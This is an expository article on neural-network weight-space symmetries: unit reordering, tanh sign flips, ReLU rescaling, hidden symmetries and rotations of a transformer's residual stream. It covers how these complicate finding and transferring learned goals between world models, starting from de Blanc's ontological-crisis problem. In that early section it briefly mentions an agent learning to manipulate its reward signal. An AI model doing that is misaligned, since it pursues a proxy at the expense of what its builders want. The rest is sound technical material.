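# Permutation and Rotation Symmetries of Neural Networks and the Transfer of Learned Goals

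## Carrying a goal from one world model to another

A weight-space symmetry of a neural network is a change of its weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Renumbering the units inside a layer is the simplest example. In some architectures, rotating the internal axes is another. Two networks can therefore hold the same information about their surroundings under different numbering and along different axes. This makes it harder to take something goal-like found in one network and locate or install it in another. Goal translation is the general task of restating a goal defined on one world model (an internal description of the environment, used for making predictions) so that it applies to another. An older version of the task, without neural networks, is easier to start with because its world models are small enough to write down.

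### De Blanc's problem

The older version of this problem comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An artificial agent has a model of the world (its "ontology") and a utility function $U$ that assigns a number to every state in that model. If the agent switches to a better model with different states, $U$ assigns no value to any of them. For example, an agent that starts with classical physics might have the goal of holding a region at a set temperature. Temperature depends on the motion of atoms, and a quantum model may contain no atoms as such, so it is unclear what the agent should try to bring about after the switch.

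One way to avoid this problem is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which remain defined however its world model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximizing the reward it receives through an input channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

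He proposes a map $\phi$ that runs backwards, from new states to old ones. To value a new state, the agent finds the old state it corresponds to and looks up the old utility, so the translated utility function is $U\circ\phi$. The correspondence may be uncertain, so $\phi$ returns a probability distribution over old states, and the lookup becomes an average:

$$U'(s')=\sum_{s}\phi(s\mid s')\,U(s)$$

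The transfer requires a good choice of $\phi$, for which he sets three requirements. First, $\phi$ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. Second, if the models are isomorphic, meaning that one is the other with its states renamed, $\phi$ should be an isomorphism. Third, if they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be an isomorphism. The second requirement matters for neural networks, because two networks can be exact relabelings of each other while somebody has written down a goal for only one of them. He concedes that it may look unnecessary, because an agent gains nothing by moving to a renamed copy of its own model.

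To measure how closely a map resembles an isomorphism, he considers only models with finitely many hidden states. At each time step, such a model takes in a motor symbol (the agent's action), moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and emits a sensor symbol (what the agent observes). For each motor symbol $m$, a matrix $T^m$ holds the transition probabilities, with one column per starting state. A matrix $A$ holds the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. He also fits a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse.

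The test for a good pair of maps is whether either model can stand in for the other, a property that computer scientists call bisimulation. Take a state of the new model, translate it with $\phi$, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back with $\phi^{-1}$. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The sensor predictions should agree as well. He measures the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the approximation $q$ equals the true distribution $p$ and grows when $q$ puts little probability on things that are likely under $p$. Summing over the columns of each matrix, he looks for the $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ that minimize

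$$\sum_{m}D_{KL}(T_1^m\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^m\phi)+D_{KL}(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_{m}D_{KL}(T_0^m\,\|\,\phi T_1^m\phi^{-1})+D_{KL}(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The sensor terms follow his prose. The formula as printed has an extra factor in each of them, and the matrix sizes then don't fit.)

The map $\phi$ leaves the motor and sensor symbols unchanged. The sum runs over the same motor symbols in both models, and $A_0\phi$ and $A_1$ have the same rows, one per sensor symbol. De Blanc treats both alphabets as fixed facts about the agent's body, so symbols such as "move left" and "I see the right-hand wall" stay the same in both models, while the names of hidden states can change.

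### Four cells, then five

His worked example is an agent in a corridor. According to the old model the corridor has four cells. The agent can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U=(0,0,0,1)$. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A hill-climbing program, started from random values, got stuck in several different local optima; the best of ten runs gave

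$$\phi(1\mid 1)=\phi(2\mid 2)=\phi(3\mid 4)=\phi(4\mid 5)=1,\qquad \phi(2\mid 3)=0.503,\quad \phi(3\mid 3)=0.496$$

Here $\phi(i\mid j)$ is the probability that new cell $j$ corresponds to old cell $i$, counting from the left, and every pairing not listed has probability zero to three figures. The new end cells map to the old end cells, the cells next to them map to their old counterparts, and the new middle cell splits about evenly between the two old interior cells. Composing with $U$ gives $(0,0,0,0,1)$, so the transferred goal is to stand at the right end, which is the answer most people would give.

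This answer depends on keeping the sensor and motor symbols fixed. A $\phi$ that mapped the new corridor onto the old one in reverse would pair "I see the left end" with "I see the right end", making the divergence infinite. If these symbols could be renamed along with the states, the corridor and its mirror image would be the same structure, and the criterion would not favor either end as the place to stand.

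The example is also a favorable one. De Blanc observes that $\phi\phi^{-1}$ and $\phi^{-1}\phi$ are both close to the identity matrix, so a round trip between the models loses little. This is true for the cells at the ends, but the new middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and goes to its two neighbors with probabilities 0.360 and 0.355. This loss doesn't affect a goal at the right end, because a sensor symbol distinguishes that cell from the others. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the translated utility would be 1 for the fourth new cell and 0.496 for the middle one, and it is much less clear what intuition to check those values against.

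He calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. Later work has asked when a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents whose predictions about everything observable already agree but whose models contain different latent variables (quantities in the model that nobody observes directly). Agreement in prediction alone does not guarantee that one agent's latents can be expressed in terms of the other's. They give conditions that do guarantee it, and show that without further assumptions no more general conditions would. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) has a version of $\phi$ for models that describe things by vectors. If $\hat\lambda$ and $\lambda$ are the two descriptions, a linear ontology translation is a linear map $\Psi$ with $\Psi\circ\hat\lambda=\lambda$. This is closer to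 the situation inside a neural network, which has vectors rather than a table of states.

### Where a goal might sit in a trained network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In a simple network, each hidden unit (a unit in a layer between the input and output) takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for a given input. If a network has a world model, a state of that model appears as all or part of an activation.

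Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have a residual stream, a vector that every block reads from and adds to. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding (the vector that stands for the input token) and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

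So where would $U$ be? Researchers have looked for learned goals in roughly three forms.

The most literal form of a learned goal is a single unit or a handful of them. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that earlier researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, always with the cheese near the top-right corner. Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (each a 16×16 grid of numbers) track where the cheese is. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels to +5.5 was often enough to send the policy to the matching region of the maze. This gave only partial control, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways that the edit missed.

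*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that under 1% of the coordinates of an activation, which it calls value neurons, are enough to predict whether a language model will go on to answer correctly. Zeroing the top 1% in layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on a set of math problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing a random 1% did no harm. The paper describes this as preliminary evidence, partly because the selected coordinates may overlap with those that simply have large values. Even if value neurons do encode the model's chance of success, such an estimate is at most one part of a goal.

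A less literal form is the readout, or probe: a function, usually linear, that turns an activation $z$ into a score,

$$r(z)=w\cdot z+b$$

where the researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples. The score might be the distance to a target, or how much of a task is done. A good fit proves less than one might hope. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, separates weak decodability, where the probe works on fresh data of the kind it was fitted to, from strong decodability, where the same probe still works after someone has changed the scene. If a red mug was the only target object in the training data, a probe for "where is the target?" may really be a probe for "where is the red mug?"

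The remaining form is the steering direction, a vector $v$ added to an activation $z$ to change what the network does. The new activation is $z+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activation for a maze without cheese from the activation for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the policy much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding it had no effect, which would be surprising if the vector simply controlled how strongly the policy seeks cheese. One can also steer with a probe by moving $z$ along $w$ until the score reaches the desired value. Readouts and steering directions are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers, but a readout measures an activation while a steering direction changes it, and in general they follow different rules when the coordinates change.

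Trained networks are messier than this account, and a linear readout is a simplification. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid worlds to a goal square. They recovered a coarse map of the grid from its activations, including the rough position of the goal, but the encoding was nonlinear, so no single weighted sum captures it. They also say that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

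A trained network does not have to contain an explicit utility function. The maze policy heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others, depending partly on how close the cheese is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goals have no unique signature inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the raw weights of any network with hidden units depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A classifier that cannot undo that choice could fail even if every network clearly encoded its task.

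### Three units in six orders

Take a network with one input $x$, three hidden ReLU units and one output:

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(3-x)$$

For $x=4$ the activation is $(4,3,0)$ and the output is 23. Swapping the first two units, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, is a weight-space symmetry. It changes the activation to $(3,4,0)$, but the output is still 23 because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

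Three units have six reorderings. Doing one after another gives a third, one of the six does nothing, and each has another that undoes it. A collection of transformations with these properties is a group. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, state the general condition: a group acts on the weights $\theta$ so that $f(g\cdot\theta,x)=f(\theta,x)$ for every member $g$ of the group, every setting $\theta$ and every input $x$. ("Every input" is the strict part. Agreement on a test set is something else.)

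The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the symmetries can turn it into. Counting only reorderings, the network above has an orbit of six settings, which all compute the same function. The stabilizer is the set of symmetries that leave the setting unchanged, and here it contains only the reordering that does nothing. If the first two units had identical weights, swapping them would change nothing, so the stabilizer would have two members and the orbit only three settings. If all three units were identical, the stabilizer would contain all six reorderings and the orbit only one setting. The sizes of the stabilizer and the orbit always multiply to six. In ReLU networks, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*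 (2026) finds that, when this rescaling is included, nontrivial stabilizers in networks with one hidden layer arise only from pairs of units that match up to scale and from units whose weights are all zero.

Now suppose that the second unit of the original network happens to measure progress towards some target. As a readout, that is $w=(0,1,0)$, and its score at $x=4$ is 3. Copy the same three numbers to the swapped network and the score is 4. Nothing about the network's behavior has changed; the readout is simply pointing at the wrong unit. Claims about individual coordinates of a residual stream are exposed in a similar way, since one can rotate the stream together with every matrix that touches it and get the same outputs, with what used to sit in one coordinate now spread over many. (In practice the coordinates of trained transformers are not quite arbitrary, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah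 (2023) discuss in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.)

If labels and axes are arbitrary, "the same goal" in two networks has to be defined by something other than unit numbers or vectors. De Blanc's corridor suggests using the networks' inputs and outputs, which don't change when hidden units are reordered and so can serve as his sensor and motor symbols. A translated readout should give the same score as the original on every shared input, and a translated steering direction should produce the same change in the output. If one network is an exact relabeling of the other, applying that relabeling to the goal satisfies both tests. Networks from separate training runs are usually not exact relabelings of each other, and then a translation can pass on every input anyone has tried and still fail on the next one.

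## Reordering, flipping and rescaling hidden units

In a feedforward network each layer feeds only the next one, and which relabelings are exact depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function inside each unit. Write a network with one hidden layer as

$$f(x)=A\,\sigma(Wx+b)+c$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Row $i$ of $W$ and entry $i$ of $b$ hold the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit $i$, and column $i$ of $A$ holds its outgoing weights. Now multiply $W$ and $b$ by an invertible matrix $g$. A change to $A$ can cancel this, but $A$ comes after $\sigma$, so $g$ first has to pass through the activation function. That means there must be a matrix $\rho(g)$ with $\sigma(gz)=\rho(g)\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. If there is, replacing $A$ with $A\rho(g)^{-1}$ restores the output:

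$$A\rho(g)^{-1}\sigma(gWx+gb)=A\rho(g)^{-1}\rho(g)\,\sigma(Wx+b)=A\,\sigma(Wx+b)$$

Zhao and colleagues derive several of the familiar symmetries from this condition. If an activation function acts the same way on every coordinate, applying a permutation matrix before or after it gives the same result, so hidden units can be reordered. Tanh is also odd, meaning that $\tanh(-t)=-\tanh(t)$, so one can flip the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias and compensate by flipping the signs of its outgoing weights. ReLU is not odd, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for any positive $c$, which gives ReLU units their rescaling symmetry, in which the bias scales along with the incoming weights. Tanh units lack this symmetry because $\tanh(2t)$ is not $2\tanh(t)$.

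Most matrices fail the test, including a 45-degree rotation. Rotating the vector $(1,-1)$ first gives $(1.41,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives $(1,0)$, which rotates to $(0.71,0.71)$. Without an activation function in the way, as in some parts of a transformer, every invertible matrix would pass.

Passing the test is sufficient for a symmetry but not necessary. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, consider units that square their input, so that $f(x)=\sum_i a_i(w_i\cdot x)^2$. This function depends on the weights only through the matrix $\sum_i a_iw_iw_i^\top$, and different sets of units can share that matrix. For instance,

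$$x_1^2+x_2^2=\left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

so here a rotation of the two units does preserve the function, although squaring does not let rotations through. A list of known symmetries therefore needs a separate proof that nothing is missing from it.

### Eight settings of one tanh network

The network $f(x)=2\tanh(x)-\tanh(3x)$ has two hidden units and no biases. Swapping the units and flipping their signs gives eight settings:

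| Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Activation at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,3)$ | $(2,\,-1)$ | $(0.7616,\,0.9951)$ |
| $(-1,\,3)$ | $(-2,\,-1)$ | $(-0.7616,\,0.9951)$ |
| $(1,\,-3)$ | $(2,\,1)$ | $(0.7616,\,-0.9951)$ |
| $(-1,\,-3)$ | $(-2,\,1)$ | $(-0.7616,\,-0.9951)$ |
| $(3,\,1)$ | $(-1,\,2)$ | $(0.9951,\,0.7616)$ |
| $(3,\,-1)$ | $(-1,\,-2)$ | $(0.9951,\,-0.7616)$ |
| $(-3,\,1)$ | $(1,\,2)$ | $(-0.9951,\,0.7616)$ |
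| $(-3,\,-1)$ | $(1,\,-2)$ | $(-0.9951,\,-0.7616)$ |

All eight give 0.5281 at $x=1$ and agree at every other input. The order of operations affects the resulting weights. Starting from the top row, flipping the first unit and then swapping gives incoming weights $(3,-1)$, while swapping and then flipping the first unit gives $(-3,1)$.

A tanh layer with $n$ units has $n!$ orders and $2^n$ choices of sign, so its orbit normally contains $n!\cdot 2^n$ settings. That is 3,715,891,200 settings for ten units, and a number with 1,321 digits for 512 units, a modest width by current standards. Each further hidden layer multiplies the total by its own count. A ReLU layer has no sign flips, but its scaling factors can be any positive numbers, so its orbit is normally $n!$ separate continuous sheets, each with $n$ dimensions.

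### When a tanh network has no other equivalents

Hecht-Nielsen (1990) used the reordering symmetry to narrow the search for good weights. As Zhao and colleagues describe his result, a certain cone in weight space contains a reordered copy of every setting of the weights, so a search can stay inside it. His result uses a known symmetry but doesn't show that there are no others.

Sussmann (1992) answered that question for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. He called a network irreducible if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. As *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) restates his theorem, swaps and sign flips generate every equivalent of an irreducible network that has the same size. A tanh network is irreducible exactly when every hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero outgoing weight,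 and no two units have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exact negatives of each other. The network in the table meets these conditions, so its eight settings are the only ones with two hidden units that compute its function. Almost every choice of weights also meets them.

Fefferman (1994) extended uniqueness to deep tanh networks. Under his conditions on the weights, the function a network computes determines even the number of layers and their widths. According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026), Vlačić and Bölcskei (2021) then showed that reordering and the identity $\tanh(t)=-\tanh(-t)$ are the only sources of redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture.

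Irreducibility is a real restriction. Give the example network a third unit with outgoing weight zero, and the new unit's incoming weight can take any value at all. Set it to $-1$. Now the outgoing weight can slide from the original $\tanh(x)$ unit to the new one without any change in the output, because

$$(2-s)\tanh(x)-s\tanh(-x)=2\tanh(x)$$

for every $s$. At $s=2$ the original unit has outgoing weight zero, so its incoming weight is free to move in turn. Repeating this, much as one uses the gap in a sliding-tile puzzle, leads from any of the eight settings to any other while the function stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues credit the general result to Şimşek and co-authors (2021), who proved that one extra unit per layer joins all the separate copies of a minimal tanh network into a single connected set.

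### Uniqueness theorems for ReLU networks

Each ReLU unit has a boundary in input space, where its weighted sum plus bias equals zero and the unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit's boundary is flat, while a deeper unit's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit. The network's output is linear between boundaries, and its slope usually changes across them. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can therefore search for the boundaries and use the bends to work out how the units connect.

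Rolnick and Kording (2020) turned this into an algorithm that recovers the weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) restate the conditions in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. The boundaries must cross in general position, with no accidental alignments. Every region where the output is linear must correspond to a single pattern of on and off units. Each unit's boundary must also meet the boundary of every unit in the next layer.

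Other theorems prove that uniquely determined settings exist but don't show how to identify them. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved this for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two units in the input and in each hidden layer. Their settings are unique among generic settings, meaning those without special coincidences in the weights. Grigsby and colleagues covered networks in which no layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, required only that the input and hidden layers have at least two units each, and their settings are unique among all settings. "Most" in the title refers to architectures. For each of these architectures, the theorem guarantees an open set of uniquely determined settings, but that set could be a small part of all the possible settings.

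*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, two ReLU networks of the same shape that agree on a limited domain must have the same weights up to reordering and positive rescaling of hidden units. This is useful because comparing two networks on every possible input is impossible.

One of these results has needed correction. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* contains a pair of networks with every hidden unit reversed:

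$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1)-6\\&\quad=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2+2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)-10\end{aligned}$$

The two networks compute the same function because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=t$. Reversing a unit therefore changes the sum by a linear function, and in this example the three linear functions add up to the constant $-4$, which the output bias absorbs. At the input $(3,3)$ both networks output $-2$, but the hidden activations are $(4,0,0)$ in one and $(0,4,4)$ in the other, so no reordering or positive rescaling of the units turns one network into the other.

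The first network satisfies the conditions of a lemma that Grigsby and colleagues based on Rolnick and Kording's theorem, so according to the lemma it should have no such twin. At best, those conditions rule out only equivalent settings that are nearby in weight space, and even this is still a conjecture in the classification paper. Grigsby and colleagues used the lemma to prove their existence theorem, but Grillo and Montúfar's theorem gives the same conclusion when the input has at least two dimensions. The reversal is also fragile, because a small change to the weights spoils the cancellation. With one hidden layer, there are settings with only the standard symmetries arbitrarily close to any setting.

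### Splitting a ReLU unit in two

Extra units bring extra freedom in ReLU networks too. The three-unit example of the previous section contained the term $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which two proportional units can replace:

$$5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-3)$$

At $x=4$ the original unit's value is 3, and the values of the new pair are 3 and 9. In general,

$$v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c_1z)+v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c_2z)$$

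whenever $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive and $v_1c_1+v_2c_2=v$. The outgoing weights 2 and 1 satisfy this, and so do 8 and $-1$. No reordering or rescaling connects those two choices. Looking at the stabilizer would not reveal the problem: it contains only the do-nothing transformation when the outgoing weights are 2 and 1, yet the network still has a continuous family of equivalents outside its orbit.

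### Hidden symmetries in deeper ReLU networks

Hidden symmetries are changes to a network's parameters that preserve its function but that reordering and rescaling cannot produce. Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways they arise in deep networks. In the simplest, a unit never switches on. Past the first hidden layer, a ReLU unit receives only nonnegative inputs, so if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it always outputs zero, and small changes to those weights don't affect the network's function.

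A weight can also have no effect because the two units it connects are never on together. Consider a second-layer unit that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)\big)$$

The inner unit with weight $w$ is on only when $x>2$. For every $w\le 1$, the outer unit is off on those inputs. All such values of $w$ therefore give the same function, although each unit is on for some inputs.

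The remaining two mechanisms involve whole layers. In the first, a later ReLU removes differences that earlier layers created, so the weights that produced those differences no longer affect the output. In the second, the activations that inputs can produce in a layer all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The weights of a unit in the next layer can then change in some directions without changing the output.

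To see how common this is, Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of randomly initialized networks. This is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes alter the function. Each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function, so the functional dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar later proved that every architecture covered by their theorem reaches this maximum for some choice of weights and biases. For each of 5,000 random settings per architecture, Grigsby and colleagues computed the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at many random inputs and counted how many of those gradients were linearly independent.

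The networks had one output, and the input was as wide as the hidden layers. Among networks with three hidden layers, 25% reached the maximum at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. When the input stayed at width 5, widening the hidden layers lowered the share slightly.

I would not apply these percentages to trained networks of practical size, since the networks tested were tiny and untrained. The test can also err in both directions. It can miss a dimension if none of the sampled inputs reveals it, so the true shares may be higher. Full dimension also doesn't rule out an isolated equivalent network elsewhere in weight space, such as the one with every unit reversed.

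### Redundancy without spare units

In tanh networks with one hidden layer, extra equivalents appear only when some unit is removable, but this is not true of deep ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar constructed an open set of deep ReLU settings that have continuous families of equivalents beyond rescaling, even though no narrower version of the architecture computes the same function. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is unique up to the standard symmetries but the whole network is not, so checking a network layer by layer can miss a redundancy. For generic networks with two hidden layers and a bottleneck shape, the paper also describes all the equivalents of a setting and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two settings compute the same function.

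Equivalent ReLU networks need not even have the same number of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei give the example

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x))=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

with two hidden layers on the left and one on the right. Both sides equal $x$ between 0 and 1 and stay constant outside that range. They translate networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1, and prove that two non-degenerate networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of that logic turn one formula into the other. This covers every symmetry, but as a set of rewriting rules. It does not supply a unit-by-unit correspondence, and between networks of different depth there may be none to find.

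Spare units can also change how a network's activations relate to one another. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) compared networks using the inner products of their activations for each pair of inputs. Reordering units or flipping their signs leaves these inner products unchanged. Yet wider ReLU networks that computed the same solution to the XOR problem (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) could have nearly uncorrelated patterns of inner products. Such networks can be built by adding units whose outgoing weights are zero or cancel out, then scaling up their incoming weights until these units dominate the activations. Among networks that compute the same function, choosing one with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases fixes the inner products under certain conditions, which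 all six of the two-unit XOR solutions in the study meet. The analysis covers only one hidden layer, and a trained network may not be at that minimum.

### Unit 17 in another network

Suppose unit 17 in a layer of 512 tanh units tracks progress towards a goal, with higher values meaning more progress. Randomly reordering the units and flipping their signs leaves the network's function unchanged, but the new unit 17 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of tracking progress in the same direction. If the unit keeps its place and only its sign flips, a readout copied from the old network ranks outcomes backwards. In a ReLU layer, rescaling preserves the ranking but breaks any fixed threshold, such as "above 3 means the goal is met".

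The same applies to the cheese-tracking channels in the maze network of Mini and colleagues. Channels can be reordered just as units can, so their numbers don't help locate the corresponding channels in a network trained from a different random start. Finding those requires comparing weights or activations, and there are algorithms for doing so.

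## Rotations of the residual stream and changes of basis inside attention

No activation function acts on the residual stream of a transformer. Attention and feedforward blocks read the stream through weight matrices, and the only nonlinear step before those matrices is a normalization, which rescales the whole vector. One can therefore apply any rotation to the stream without changing the network's output, provided that the weights that read from the stream and write to it change to match.

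### Rotating the stream

Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. For a stream vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates and length $\|h\|$, it computes

$$n(h)=\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, so that $Q^\top Q=I$. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, and therefore

$$n(Qh)=\sqrt d\,\frac{Qh}{\|Qh\|}=Q\,n(h)$$

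Rotating before the normalization gives the same result as rotating after it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this fact to build a symmetry of the whole network. With vectors written as columns, the new weights are

$$e\to Qe,\qquad W_{\text{in}}\to W_{\text{in}}Q^\top,\qquad W_{\text{out}}\to QW_{\text{out}},\qquad b_{\text{out}}\to Qb_{\text{out}},\qquad W_U\to W_UQ^\top$$

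Here $e$ is a token's embedding, $W_{\text{in}}$ stands for every matrix that reads the stream, and $W_{\text{out}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ stand for every matrix and bias that write to it. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final stream vector into a score for each possible next token. Biases that a block adds after reading the stream do not change.

To see that the outputs don't change, follow one token through the network. Its stream vector starts as $Qe$ instead of $e$. The first block reads

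$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top n(Qe)=W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,n(e)=W_{\text{in}}\,n(e)$$

which is exactly what it read before, so everything inside the block proceeds as before, including the attention and the activation function. If the block used to add $y$ to the stream, it now adds $Qy$, and the new stream vector is $Qe+Qy=Q(e+y)$. Every later block repeats this pattern. At the end, the $Q^\top$ in the new unembedding matrix cancels the rotation.

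A stream with two coordinates is enough for a check by hand. Leave out the constant $\sqrt d$ and take

$$h=(3,4),\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The normalized vector is $(0.6,0.8)$, and a reading unit with weights $(2,1)$ computes 2. After the rotation the stream vector is $(-1.4,4.8)$, which still has length 5 and normalizes to $(-0.28,0.96)$. The unit's new weights are $(0.4,2.2)$, so it again computes $0.4\times(-0.28)+2.2\times0.96=2$.

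### Learned gains and LayerNorm

RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate of the normalized vector by a learned gain. These gains do not commute with rotations, because they stretch some axes more than others, so they are moved into the next matrix before anything is rotated. If $D_g$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, a block first computes $W_{\text{in}}D_g\,n(h)$, so one can replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}D_g$ and set all the gains to 1. The query, key and value matrices of an attention block share one normalization, so each is multiplied by the same $D_g$. The gains of the final normalization go into the unembedding matrix.

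The older LayerNorm needs an extra step. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, applies gains and adds a learned offset. Ashkboos and colleagues move the mean subtraction back into the embeddings and into every matrix and any bias that writes to the stream. The stream's coordinates then always average zero, so LayerNorm has no mean left to subtract. The standard deviation of a zero-mean vector equals its root mean square, so the normalization reduces to RMSNorm. Multiplying the offset by $W_{\text{in}}$ gives a constant, which is added to the reading layer's bias.

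The resulting network uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. A network that keeps LayerNorm allows fewer rotations, because subtracting the mean removes the component along $(1,1,\dots,1)$, and $Q$ must map that axis to itself.

### Why stretching the stream fails

Without normalization, any invertible matrix $M$ could replace $Q$. The blocks would write $My$ instead of $y$ and read through $W_{\text{in}}M^{-1}$. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that with RMSNorm, $M$ must be a rotation or reflection multiplied by a constant.

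If $M$ doubles the first of two coordinates, the reading matrices cannot compensate. To do so, they would need a single matrix $T$ that satisfies $n(Mh)=T\,n(h)$ for every $h$. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each normalize to the same result with and without the doubling, so $T$ would have to be the identity. But $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,1)$, which points in a different direction and therefore normalizes to a different result, so $T$ cannot be the identity.

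The general proof is short. Write out $n(Mh)=T\,n(h)$ and multiply by $M^{-1}$:

$$M^{-1}T\,h=\frac{\|h\|}{\|Mh\|}\,h\qquad\text{for every }h\neq0$$

So $M^{-1}T$ sends every vector to a multiple of itself. A linear map can do this only if the multiple is the same for all vectors, so $\|Mh\|/\|h\|$ is a constant $c$. A matrix that changes all lengths by the same factor has the form $M=cQ$. In practice $c$ must be 1, because implementations add a small number $\epsilon$ inside the normalization to avoid dividing by zero.

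For LayerNorm, the same argument gives $M=cQ+\mathbf 1a^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, $Q$ leaves $\mathbf 1$ fixed, and $a$ is any vector that keeps $M$ invertible. The term $\mathbf 1a^\top$ adds the same number to every coordinate, and the next LayerNorm subtracts it.

The proof requires the identity to hold for every nonzero $h$. Actual inputs produce only some of these vectors, and if the vectors they produce all lay in a smaller subspace, one could stretch the stream outside that subspace without affecting any output. The proof also covers only changes of coordinates that the neighboring matrices can undo, so it doesn't show that a transformer has no other symmetries.

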